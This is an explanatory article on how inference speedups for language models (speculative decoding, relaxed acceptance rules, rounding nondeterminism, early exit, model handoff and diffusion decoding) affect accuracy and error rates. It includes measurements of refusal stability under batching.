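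The two versions of an answer matched character for character in 2,592 of 2,859 comparisons, or 90.66%. In 10 of the 267 that differed, the safety label changed, for instance from refusal to compliance or the reverse. Refusal rates for harmful requests were the same with and without the draft in all three pairs.

The study's headline figure is a largest effect size of 0.024 on refusals. The measure is Cohen's h, which compares two proportions by the formula

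h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Statisticians conventionally treat effect sizes below 0.2 as trivial. Here, 0.024 means a refusal rate of 78% instead of 79%. The gap appeared only in runs where Kadadekar had also switched the chip to a coarser number format, so speculative decoding probably didn't cause it. The same switch produced a slightly larger effect, 0.054, on the prompts designed to trick the model.

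Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a collection of human judgements. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, while the normal draft refused 93%. When each draft was paired with the unchanged target, the outputs matched in all 4,006 samples. The proof predicts this result, and Kadadekar presents it as a check that the software works as intended, not as a discovery.

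The test covers only temperature zero, where the system keeps a proposal only if it is the target's top choice. At higher temperatures the check involves random draws, which give programming mistakes more ways to affect the output. The targets in the paired comparisons had 3 billion weights or fewer. A 70-billion-weight target run with a draft refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but Kadadekar did not run that target alone for comparison. For each pair of models, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 to 8 percentage points.

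The total of over 60,000 samples also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 24,000 of them came from repeating the experiment with new random seeds. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the repeats produced identical text and added little information.

### How rounding changes an answer

Rounding explains why 9% of the answers in Kadadekar's test differed, even if the method is exact. It is also the main objection to the claim that speed alone changes nothing.

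Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down, so the final sum is 1 instead of 1.0078.

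A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for each token. To save time, a chip splits a long sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (the number of requests being processed together). A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Speculative decoding has a similar effect, because the chip organizes its sums differently when it checks five tokens at once than when it computes one.

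These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks first, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With greedy decoding, the first set-up writes "know" and the second writes "have". Each then continues from a different text, so the two answers can become very different. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, and their long outputs contain many places where the chosen token could change.

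Yuan and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. All runs used greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same answer every time. In BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, both standard deviations fell to zero.

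A different chip adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the same weights at the same precision don't guarantee the same text. A customer who compares one answer from each service will often see differences, even if everything Cerebras says is true. But rounding also affects the slower standard service, which will give different answers to the same prompt as its batch sizes change. These differences therefore weaken the case for Ultrafast less than they may seem to.

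### More errors, or different ones

A standard deviation of 9 points measures the spread of the scores around their average, not a fall in the average. AIME'24 has only 30 problems. If the model had an even chance of solving each one, independently on every set-up, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9.1 points, which is close to the measured spread. On a set of 500 easier problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

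There is also no obvious reason why rounding would make wrong answers more likely. It changes the model's choice only where the top tokens were almost equally likely, and the direction of the change doesn't depend on which token is better. With random sampling, chance would decide between "know" and "have" anyway, and rounding only shifts the odds slightly. So rounding mostly changes which questions a model gets wrong and leaves the number of wrong answers about the same. However, Yuan and colleagues set out to measure reproducibility, and their results don't rule out a small effect on average accuracy.

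Reshuffled errors can still matter to a user. If a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time depending on rounding, each run gets about 70 right. If rounding never varied, the same 70 or so would succeed every time. Because it varies, only 62 or 63 tasks succeed in all three of three runs, while 77 or 78 succeed in at least one. The variation is therefore a problem when every run has to succeed, but useful when a test suite can pick out the correct answer from several runs.

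### Batching and refusals

Rounding would be more worrying if it pushed outputs in one direction, for example by turning borderline refusals into compliance. Kadadekar (May 2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested for this bias by giving models the same prompts in different batch sizes, again with greedy decoding.

In three small models, automatic scoring initially found that changing the batch size altered 0.51% of safety labels but only 0.14% of labels on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scoring program had misread one of the refusals. Correcting for these errors lowered the rate for safety labels to about 0.16%.

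The apparent bias also disappeared in a larger test of 15 models. Safety labels changed about as often as other labels, at 0.94 times the rate. Of the changes between refusing and complying, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the models whose wording changed most with batch size also changed their refusals most. A model's type of safety training didn't predict its rate.

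In one part of the study, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, though the test could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 answers that flipped between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe. This imbalance is hard to interpret because batch sharing was confirmed from the logs in only 22.1% of cases. The study also relied on one person's reading of the 63 answers and provides little evidence about very large models.

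Operators can remove most of this variation if they need to. Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. Ordinary vLLM changed 22 of the labels again, while its batch-invariant mode changed no labels or text. Yuan and colleagues propose another remedy, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. Both methods slow generation, because a fixed order prevents the software from choosing the quickest way to split each sum, and 32-bit arithmetic takes longer.

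For people who evaluate models, it is easier to sample several answers to each question and report the average with its margin of error, as Yuan and colleagues recommend. They can't tell from one greedy run on 30 problems whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a different batch size.

### When the target model is at fault

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026), published in September, appeared to contradict the proof. It studied whether models stick to a given document when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The target model was Qwen3-14B, and the draft model was a much smaller Qwen model. On 200 such conflicts, standard speculative decoding scored only 38.5 out of 100 for faithfulness to the document. The paper attributes the low score to the draft model, which it describes as proposing tokens from memory instead of from the evidence.

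Exact speculative decoding can't make the output less faithful than the target model's own. If the draft proposes a remembered fact that the target considers unlikely, the system will usually reject it, so an unfaithful token appears only as often as the target would have written it. Showing that speculative decoding reduced faithfulness would require the score of Qwen3-14B alone on the same 200 conflicts, which the paper's comparison doesn't include.

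Other results in the same paper suggest that the score of 38.5 came from the target model. On a separate set of questions with conflicting information, tokens that agreed with the document had an average probability of 18.73% with the target alone and 18.91% with standard speculative decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the target alone scored 91.35% and the accelerated version 91.32%. The paper correctly explains that checking proposals leaves the target's distribution unchanged, so speculative decoding preserves any bias the target already has. This explanation conflicts with the paper's account of the score of 38.5.

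Qwen3-14B would probably have scored about as badly without any acceleration. The software used in that experiment may instead have been inexact, because of a bug or a relaxed acceptance rule. Running the target model alone on the 200 conflicts would settle the matter, because it would score near 38.5 if the model was at fault and much higher if the software was.

SFAD, the method the paper proposes, is deliberately inexact. Chen and colleagues trained their draft model to follow documents closely. Where the draft model is confident and its predictions differ strongly from the target's, which happens for about 22% of tokens, the system raises the probabilities of the tokens the draft favors. Faithfulness on the 200 conflicts rose to 85.2, and generation was still 2.48 times as fast as without a draft. Exact acceleration could not have produced that gain, because it reproduces the target's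 faults.

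## The view that shortcuts put errors into the text

The proof behind speculative decoding covers only the exact check. Many systems gain further speed through approximate acceleration, such as accepting draft tokens that the exact check would reject, skipping part of the model's computation, or letting a smaller model write some of the answer. Unlike SFAD, most of these shortcuts are designed only for speed, and any of them can change the error rate per answer.

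### Why developers relax the check

The exact check rejects good text if the target model would have worded it differently. *SelfJudge* (2025) gives the example of a draft containing "It's a strong instrument" where the target model would generate "It is a strong instrument". The meaning is the same, but the system discards the draft from the first differing token onwards.

A better draft model doesn't solve the problem. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to check answers written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. With greedy decoding, Llama accepted only about two tokens before the first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries.

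These rejections limit speed. If each proposal has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass of the target model yields at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens on average, however many tokens the draft model writes. At 95%, the limit is 20. Relaxing the acceptance rule raises the acceptance rate without a better draft model.

### How relaxed rules change the output

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (July 2026) sorts relaxed rules into two families. As before, p(x) is the target model's probability for a token x, and q(x) is the draft model's.

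Truncation-based rules accept every draft token in an allowed set and reject all others. In a method called SpecCascade, the set contains each token whose target probability is at least some fraction of the top token's. Another method, typical acceptance, uses a cutoff that falls when the target is less certain. By the study's formula, the output probability of an allowed token is

P(x) = q(x) ÷ (sum of q over the allowed set)

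and every other token has probability zero. The target decides which tokens may appear, but the draft decides how often each one does.

Collaborative rules blend the two models. The simplest accepts a token with probability min(1, [λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)] / q(x)), where λ is the target's share of the blend. The output probability is then

P(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)

Another collaborative rule uses a lenience factor ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, and accepts a token with probability

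min(1, p(x) / (ℓ · q(x)))

At ℓ = 1, this is the exact check. Below 1, a token with q(x) > p(x) keeps the draft's probability q(x) up to a cap of p(x)/ℓ. A token with q(x) < p(x) ends up with a probability between q(x) and p(x).

The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which the draft overrates B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, or exact check | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
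| Draft model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal blend (λ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lenience factor 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| Lenience factor 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Allowed set, cutoff at 40% of the top token | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Target model with the same cutoff | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

With a lenience factor of 0.5, the ratio p/(ℓq) is 3 for A, 1.2 for B and 2 for C. All three are above 1, so the system accepts every draft token and the output follows the draft. The most likely token changes from A to B. If A is correct and B is wrong, the chance of writing B rises from 30% to 50%, even though the large model still checks every token. With a factor of 0.8, the system accepts a drafted B three times in four, and A remains the most likely token.

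### The right comparison

Removing unlikely tokens can improve accuracy by itself, because it stops the target from occasionally sampling a bad one. A truncation-based rule removes those tokens but also replaces the target's relative probabilities for the remaining tokens with the draft's. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* argues that earlier papers missed the resulting harm because they compared these rules with a target that sampled from all its tokens, so the benefit of the cutoff masked the harm of following the draft. The right baseline is the target with the same cutoff and an exact check, as in the last row of the table.

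In the study's EAGLE-3 results, whether SpecCascade appears to improve accuracy depends on the baseline. EAGLE-3 is a form of speculative decoding in which a small add-on to the target model drafts a tree of alternative continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, SpecCascade scored 76.16%, which is higher than ordinary EAGLE-3 (73.20%) but slightly lower than the target with the same kind of cutoff and an exact check (76.88%).

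Typical acceptance did much worse, scoring 69.84% on MATH against 76.12% for its matched baseline. It also trailed by about 5 to 9 points in coding, multilingual knowledge and tool use. It was faster on MATH, generating 163 tokens a second against the baseline's 140. If both methods' answers were equally long, typical acceptance produced about 7% more correct answers an hour and 47% more wrong ones.

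The study uses a theorem to explain why relaxed rules do worse with EAGLE-3. In ordinary speculative decoding, the distortion shrinks to zero as the draft model approaches the target. Under EAGLE-3, the system checks candidates in a fixed order and takes the first allowed one, so it always writes the same token where the target would sometimes choose another. A better draft model doesn't remove this difference. But greedy decoding also writes the same token every time, so the theorem proves that the output departs from the target's probabilities, not that it is less accurate.

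The study also reports that the gap between SpecCascade and its matched baseline grows with difficulty, from 0.38 percentage points on the school problems in GSM8K to 6.67 points on AIME. This is plausible, since harder problems need longer answers, with more places where the draft can introduce an error. But these gaps amount to only five of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and two of the 30 in AIME.

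Other results in the study show less harm. With a 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 target and a 0.5-billion-weight draft, SpecCascade's average score was within a point of its matched baseline on all four main tests. It was also no faster in tokens per second, so there was little reason to use it. With Qwen3-8B under EAGLE-3, typical acceptance lost 5 points on tool use but gained 6 on coding, and its coding score jumped between 49% and 70% as the cutoff changed. Relaxed rules can cause errors, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the models and the task.

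Some of the errors are systematic. In one tool-use problem, the tool needed x**2, Python's notation for x squared. SpecCascade wrote x^2, the form the draft model was more likely to produce. The same substitution occurred 14 times across different cutoffs and random seeds, and never in the other direction.

### Capping the draft's overconfidence

The best defence of relaxed rules is that some mistakes matter far more than others. Suppose the draft gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the target gives it 0.01. An equal blend of the two writes the token about 20% of the time, while a lenience factor of 0.5 caps it at 2%. Lenience therefore allows moderate disagreements, such as the one over B, but blocks most tokens to which the target gives a very low probability.

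*Revisiting Lossy Verification* tested the cap on 378 programming problems. With exact checking, the models solved about 76%. With a blended rule, they solved between 75.1% and 75.9% when the cap was used, depending on the setting, and between 50.3% and 66.1% when it wasn't. Across the four main tests, results with lenience stayed close to those with exact checking for both ordinary pairs of models.

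The cap also limits the gain in speed. On the programming problems, a rule that followed the draft up to the cap accepted only 3% more tokens per round than exact checking. The best variant in the study accepted 3.7% more with no loss of accuracy.

The cap also doesn't guarantee that errors stay rare, because a factor of 0.5 can double the probability of any token and so, in the worst case, double the error rate per token. The measured accuracy shows this worst case didn't occur on these tasks, presumably because most of the extra tokens were harmless or the model recovered from them.

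### Training a judge

Bachmann and colleagues tried to separate harmless differences from mistakes directly. They noticed that a large model responds to errors in the text it is continuing. After the words "The capital of France is Berlin", Llama-3.1-405B generated text that called the statement a joke and gave Paris as the capital. This suggested that the model's internal values for a token contain information about whether the token is wrong.

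The team collected 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and marked the mistakes by hand. They then trained a small judge, a single layer with about 16,400 weights, to recognize mistaken tokens from the target model's internal values. The system accepts a draft token if it passes either the exact check or the judge's check.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the draft model, the judge raised the average number of tokens per round from 6.3 to 19.7. In optimized software, the system ran 3.9 times as fast as the 405-billion-weight model alone, compared with 1.78 times for the exact check. The headline speedup of over 9 times was measured on slower, unoptimized software. Accuracy on the standard tests was almost the same as the target's. A simpler rule, which accepted any token among the target's top five, scored barely better than the draft model.

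The judge is less dependable on tasks unlike its training data. When the team retrained it without any programming examples, the score on a set of programming problems fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The draft model alone scored 71.3%, so the judge lost about two-fifths of the large model's advantage. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the mathematical guarantee and that new kinds of task need new annotated data.

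*Revisiting Lossy Verification* tested a later method, AutoJudge, which labels its own training data. AutoJudge swaps a draft token into the target's answer, lets the target finish, and marks the token as important if the final result changes. With the 72-billion-weight Qwen target, AutoJudge scored 85.80% on MATH at its strictest setting and 65.20% at its most relaxed, compared with 76.47% for exact checking.

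The gain on MATH is surprising, because the extra tokens came from a model with only half a billion weights. A cutoff on the target's probabilities, which also keeps the target from sampling unlikely tokens, left the score at about 76%, so avoiding those tokens does not seem to explain the gain. The study attributes it to the judge's training data, which was mostly mathematics. On other tasks, the same strict setting matched exact checking in coding but was about 4 points worse in tool use and 8 points worse in multilingual knowledge. So a judge can improve on the target in one field and add errors in another, which an operator who tests only mathematics would miss.

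### Longer answers

A relaxed rule can also fail to save time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, point out that exact checking leaves the average length of an answer unchanged, while relaxed checking may not. The number of passes through the target model changes roughly by

relative number of passes ≈ relative answer length ÷ relative tokens per pass

If a rule yields 30% more tokens per pass but makes answers 50% longer, the system needs about 15% more passes than before.

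The team tested five relaxed rules on six benchmarks and twelve pairs of target and draft models, for 360 combinations. At the most relaxed settings, each pass produced an average of 1.34 times as many tokens as under the exact rule, but answers were 1.54 times as long. A few extreme cases raised the average length. In the median combination, answers were only 8% longer and the number of passes fell by 7%.

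Accuracy dropped by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations that the team could score as right or wrong. Some of these drops are due to chance, because a single extra failure on a 30-problem test counts as a drop. But under the three most aggressive rules, accuracy fell by an average of 14 to 21 points, which is too much to be due to chance. The worst results came with the largest cuts in the number of passes. On one set of programming problems, a rule cut passes by 56%, and accuracy fell from 58% to 2%.

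Wang and colleagues traced the problem to tokens to which the target model gave a low probability. For four of the five rules, the tokens that only the relaxed check accepted had a median target probability between 0.01 and 0.09. In reasoning models, most of the added text was reasoning. The team doesn't know why an unlikely token lengthens the reasoning, but sampling at a higher temperature, which also produces more unlikely tokens, had the same effect.

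Part of the accuracy was lost because many models used up their token limit while still thinking and never gave an answer. When the team forced 1,132 such runs to stop thinking near the limit and answer, the number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439. In these runs, the model could often still find the correct answer, but the shortcut had delayed it.

One rule in the same tests lost only half a point of accuracy on average and needed 14% fewer passes. Unlike the others, it can reject tokens that the exact check would accept, and the extra tokens it accepts are usually the target's first or second choice. This agrees with the evidence on capping that a relaxed rule keeps its accuracy by staying close to the target, which leaves only a modest gain in speed.

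### Stopping at a lower layer

A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and its best guess often stops changing before the last layer. Early exit saves time by stopping at that point. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score, such as the gap between the two highest token probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs the current best guess and skips the remaining layers.

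An early exit also affects later tokens. Each layer uses the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens, and a skipped layer has stored none. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) passed the output of the last computed layer up to the skipped layers, which each computed their own keys and values from it. They tested this on an eight-layer model that summarized news articles, stopping each token at the earliest layer whose prediction matched the top layer's. The model used an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference texts, against 38.32 for the full model. When the team instead copied the last computed layer's keys and values to the skipped layers, the score fell to 23.02.

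A real system can't know in advance what the top layer will choose, so it needs a threshold. Schuster and colleagues' method, CALM, sets this threshold by the quality of whole answers. The operator chooses a tolerated difference δ between the early-exit answer and the full model's answer, and a small risk ε. CALM then runs both versions on a set of sample prompts and picks a threshold for which

P(average difference ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

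With ε = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the procedure picks a threshold whose average difference exceeds δ. CALM made generation up to about three times as fast under such guarantees. The guarantee covers the average over prompts similar to the samples, so a single answer can still be much worse. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new kinds of task.

The same work examined whether early mistakes cost more than late ones. The team replaced one token in a summary with the model's tenth choice and let the model continue. The earlier the replacement, the worse the final text, because more of the summary followed from it. Replacing a token with the first layer's guess did much less harm, since that guess was usually right. CALM therefore uses a threshold that loosens as the text goes on:

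threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

Here λ is the basic threshold, N is the maximum length and τ sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at about 0.72.

Later work on larger models found the same pattern. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding* (2025) reports that skipping layers near the start of an answer lowered performance more than skipping them later. Its method uses fewer layers as the text grows, on the reasoning that later tokens have more context and are easier to predict.

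Shortcuts also start changing the text very early. *Precision on Demand* (2026) compared two versions of a small model, one with its weights stored in fewer bits. Across 150 problems, the low-precision version's output first differed from the other's after a median of two tokens, usually where the model was uncertain. A different token isn't necessarily a mistake, but a system that protects only the later parts of an answer would miss most of these first differences.

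Early exit can speed up current models less than the 2022 results suggest. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer at which the top choice of token stops changing in six models. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers. In the models that use all their weights for every token, the layers above the average settling point held only 7% to 24% of the weights. Even if a system could skip exactly those layers, it would generate text at most about 1.3 times as fast. A larger speedup would require stopping before many tokens have settled, so the system would write some tokens that the full model would not have chosen.

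### Handing sentences to a smaller model

Position in the text is a rough guide to difficulty, especially in long reasoning, where hard and easy passages alternate. Another shortcut uses the large model for the hard passages and a smaller one for the easy ones. *RelayGen* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) identifies the easy passages by looking for words that tend to come before them.

The large model first solved 40 competition problems four times each. For every occurrence of words such as "thus", "wait" and "so", the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred its top token over the second-ranked token during the rest of the sentence. The rest of the sentence was often easy after "thus", but not reliably easy after "so". In use, the large model writes until it produces one of the selected words. The small model then finishes the sentence, and the large model resumes. After the reasoning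 ends, the small model also writes the final answer.

Writing that final answer takes very little skill. When Song and colleagues gave the finished reasoning of Qwen3-32B to a model with 0.6 billion weights, the small model's answer matched the large model's in 727 of 728 cases. Errors are more likely when the small model takes over in the middle of the reasoning.

When Qwen3-32B was paired with a 1.7-billion-weight model, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 70.00% to 68.33%. That is a difference of two in 120 attempts, which could easily be chance. The small model alone scored 31.67%. A second pair of models lost 3.3 points on AIME and 3.8 on graduate-level science questions. When the system switched models at every candidate word instead of only the selected ones, the Qwen pair's AIME score fell to 60.00%.

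An earlier method, Speculative Thinking, relied too heavily on the small model. The large model wrote only about a quarter of the tokens, and the method scored only 40.83% on the same problems. It ran 2.21 times as fast as the large model alone, almost the same as RelayGen combined with EAGLE-3, which ran 2.20 times as fast. RelayGen on its own was only 1.29 times as fast, while EAGLE-3 with an exact check was 1.79 times as fast. Most of the combined speedup therefore came from EAGLE-3, whose exact check leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Switching models added about 23% more speed, at some risk to accuracy.

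## Writing many tokens at once

With the shortcuts described so far, the model still writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead fills in a whole block of tokens in parallel over several steps, so one reading of the weights can yield many tokens. This can make it very fast, but it also creates a kind of error that left-to-right models don't make.

### Filling a block in steps

Developers train a diffusion language model by damaging ordinary text and having the model predict the original token at each position. Masked diffusion replaces some tokens with a blank marker, while another version uses random tokens from the vocabulary. The damage can range from a few tokens to the whole block.

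To write new text, the model starts from a block that is entirely blank or random:

1. In one pass, the model computes probabilities for every position in the block.
2. The system commits some of the predictions, usually those with the highest confidence.
3. The other positions stay blank or receive new random tokens.
4. The model makes another pass with the committed tokens as context, and so on until the block is finished. It then starts the next block.

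DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026, works on blocks of 256 random tokens. It makes at most 48 passes over each block, but averages about 12 because it stops once its predictions are confident and no longer change.

Each pass takes about the same time however many tokens the system commits, so

generation speed = tokens committed per pass ÷ time per pass

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model averages 19.74 tokens and 13.56 milliseconds per pass on an H100 chip, or 1,456 tokens a second. A pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass that produces one token because, like speculative decoding, it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users at once, and from about 32 simultaneous requests, an ordinary model produces more text in total on the same chip.

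### Two words chosen in the same pass

Suppose a sentence needs the name of a city, "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, and each word is one token. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" a 50% probability each for the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the system draws both words in the same pass, it draws them independently, so "New Angeles" and "Los York" are as likely as the two real names.

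| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| New | 25% | 25% |
| Los | 25% | 25% |

Half the time, the text names a city that doesn't exist, "New Angeles" or "Los York". A left-to-right model avoids this mistake because, after drawing "New", it gives "York" a probability of nearly 100%.

The size of the loss is the amount of information the two words share. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of one bit. Taken separately, the two words have one bit each. As a pair they have only one bit in total, because the first word settles the second. The shared information is therefore

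1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

For a longer text, the same quantity is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole text. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that writes everything in one pass must miss the true distribution by at least this much, however well it is trained. The gap is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions. With several passes, only the information shared by tokens within the same pass counts. Using fewer passes never reduces the smallest possible gap, which is zero when each pass commits one token.

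The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. Suppose a model has to put four customers' names into a random order. If it fills all four places at once, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely results, and only 24 use each name once, so it succeeds 9.4% of the time. If it fills two places per pass, it succeeds 37.5% of the time, and if it fills one, it always succeeds. Reversing the list involves no such loss, because the input alone determines which name goes in each place.

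Kang and colleagues found this pattern in Mercury, a commercial diffusion model. Mercury reversed lists of 5 to 20 names almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them fell sharply as the lists grew. Ordinary models did better at shuffling than at reversing, which requires an exact order.

A model makes few such errors when it is nearly certain of each token, because low-entropy tokens can depend only weakly on one another. DiffusionGemma's decoding procedure relies on this. It accepts positions in order of increasing entropy and stops once the entropies of the accepted positions total more than 0.1. In the city example, each word's entropy is far above that limit, so the system accepts at most one word and predicts the other again in the next pass.

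Training can also reduce a model's uncertainty. After the first stage of DiffusionGemma's training, the model often repeated itself endlessly when limited to 48 passes. Its confidence rose inside these loops, so the system stopped early and kept the bad text. A second stage rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer passes. Tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on two difficult tests rose by 10 points. In rare cases the model still repeats words, as in "the the the", which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes to the small number of passes.

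### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model with the same basic architecture and about 25 billion weights, so the two can be compared. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) wrote in Google's launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, that the new model is up to four times as fast but has lower overall quality. They recommended the standard model where quality matters most.

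NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists results on 15 tests, and Gemma 4 leads on 14 of them. On the AIME 2026 competition problems, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% and Gemma 4 88.3%. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 77.6% and 82.6%. DiffusionGemma led only on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, by 11.0% to 8.7%. When the models could search for information, Gemma 4 led on that exam by 17.2% to 11.9%.

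These gaps reflect both parallel writing and retraining, which changed the weights. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, so the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* tested the retrained weights both that way and in parallel. The table gives scores in percent, with thinking switched on.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
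| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |

The drop from the first column to the second comes from retraining, and the drop from the second to the third comes from switching to parallel writing. On AIME, retraining lowered the score by 4.1 points and the switch lowered it by a further 15.1. On MMLU Pro, retraining lowered the score by 3.8 points and the switch by only 1.2. Parallel writing therefore seems to do the most harm on long calculations and little on knowledge questions.

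This split was different with thinking switched off. The AIME scores were then 80.0%, 57.5% and 50.8%, so retraining accounted for most of the loss. On LiveCodeBench without thinking, parallel writing scored slightly higher than left-to-right writing with the same weights (60.6% against 58.3%).

The second drop also has causes other than tokens that clash because the system chose them together. Across seven tests, the retrained model wrote about 30% more tokens per answer when writing left to right than in parallel, which gave it more room to reason. Its last stage of training aimed to make parallel mode faster, which may have reduced quality somewhat. On MMMU Pro, a test with images, the parallel model scored 54.3% with thinking and 66.0% without, partly because it sometimes failed to mark the end of its thinking.

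On the same seven tests, DiffusionGemma averaged 1,479 tokens a second and about 4,000 tokens per answer. Gemma 4, running with speculative decoding, averaged 303 tokens a second and about 7,200 tokens per answer. If each model ran continuously, DiffusionGemma would produce roughly 1,330 answers an hour and Gemma 4 about 150. At their average error rates of 19% and 11%, about 255 of DiffusionGemma's hourly answers would be wrong, compared with about 16 of Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma's error rate is less than twice Gemma 4's, but it would produce about 16 times as many wrong answers per hour and about eight times as many correct ones.

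Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) tested DiffusionGemma independently in *Blurring the Block Boundaries* and found similar accuracy, with 73.7% on GPQA Diamond and 73.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. On the public Hugging Face software, the model averaged only 119 tokens a second over ten tests. It still committed about 25 tokens per pass, so the passes were much slower than in Google's optimized set-up.

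### Loosening the confidence threshold

Many diffusion systems use a simpler rule than DiffusionGemma's. They commit every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the single most probable token if none does. A lower threshold speeds up generation by committing more tokens per pass, but it also accepts more doubtful ones, as a relaxed acceptance rule does in speculative decoding.

In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy in LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights, using Fast-dLLM, a decoding method based on such a threshold. When they lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 24.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and from 43.3% to 27.4% on HumanEval, another programming test.

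At 0.9, by contrast, the extra speed does not seem to have reduced accuracy. LLaDA scored 39.6% on MBPP and 43.3% on HumanEval when it committed one token per pass. Fast-dLLM was at least as accurate on both tests and 5.6 times as fast.

Even a strict threshold can fail on some tasks, and no single setting is both safe and fast for every task. Suppose a model has to replace any one name in a list of 20 with a new name. At each position, the old name is correct 95% of the time, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts all 20 old names in the first pass. The system then returns the list unchanged, which is always wrong, even though the model's probability for each name was right. Kang and colleagues show that the threshold would have to be at least 0.95 here, and higher for longer lists.

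Confidence can also lead a system to write tokens in the wrong order. Models are often confident near the end of a block, because answers tend to follow a standard format. In an example from He and colleagues, the system fixed its final answer at $1,330 before finishing the calculation, which would have given $1,430. When they made the system fill in the answer last, accuracy on such problems rose from 57.0% to 62.3%. Requiring every number to come before the results that depend on it raised accuracy to 72.0%.

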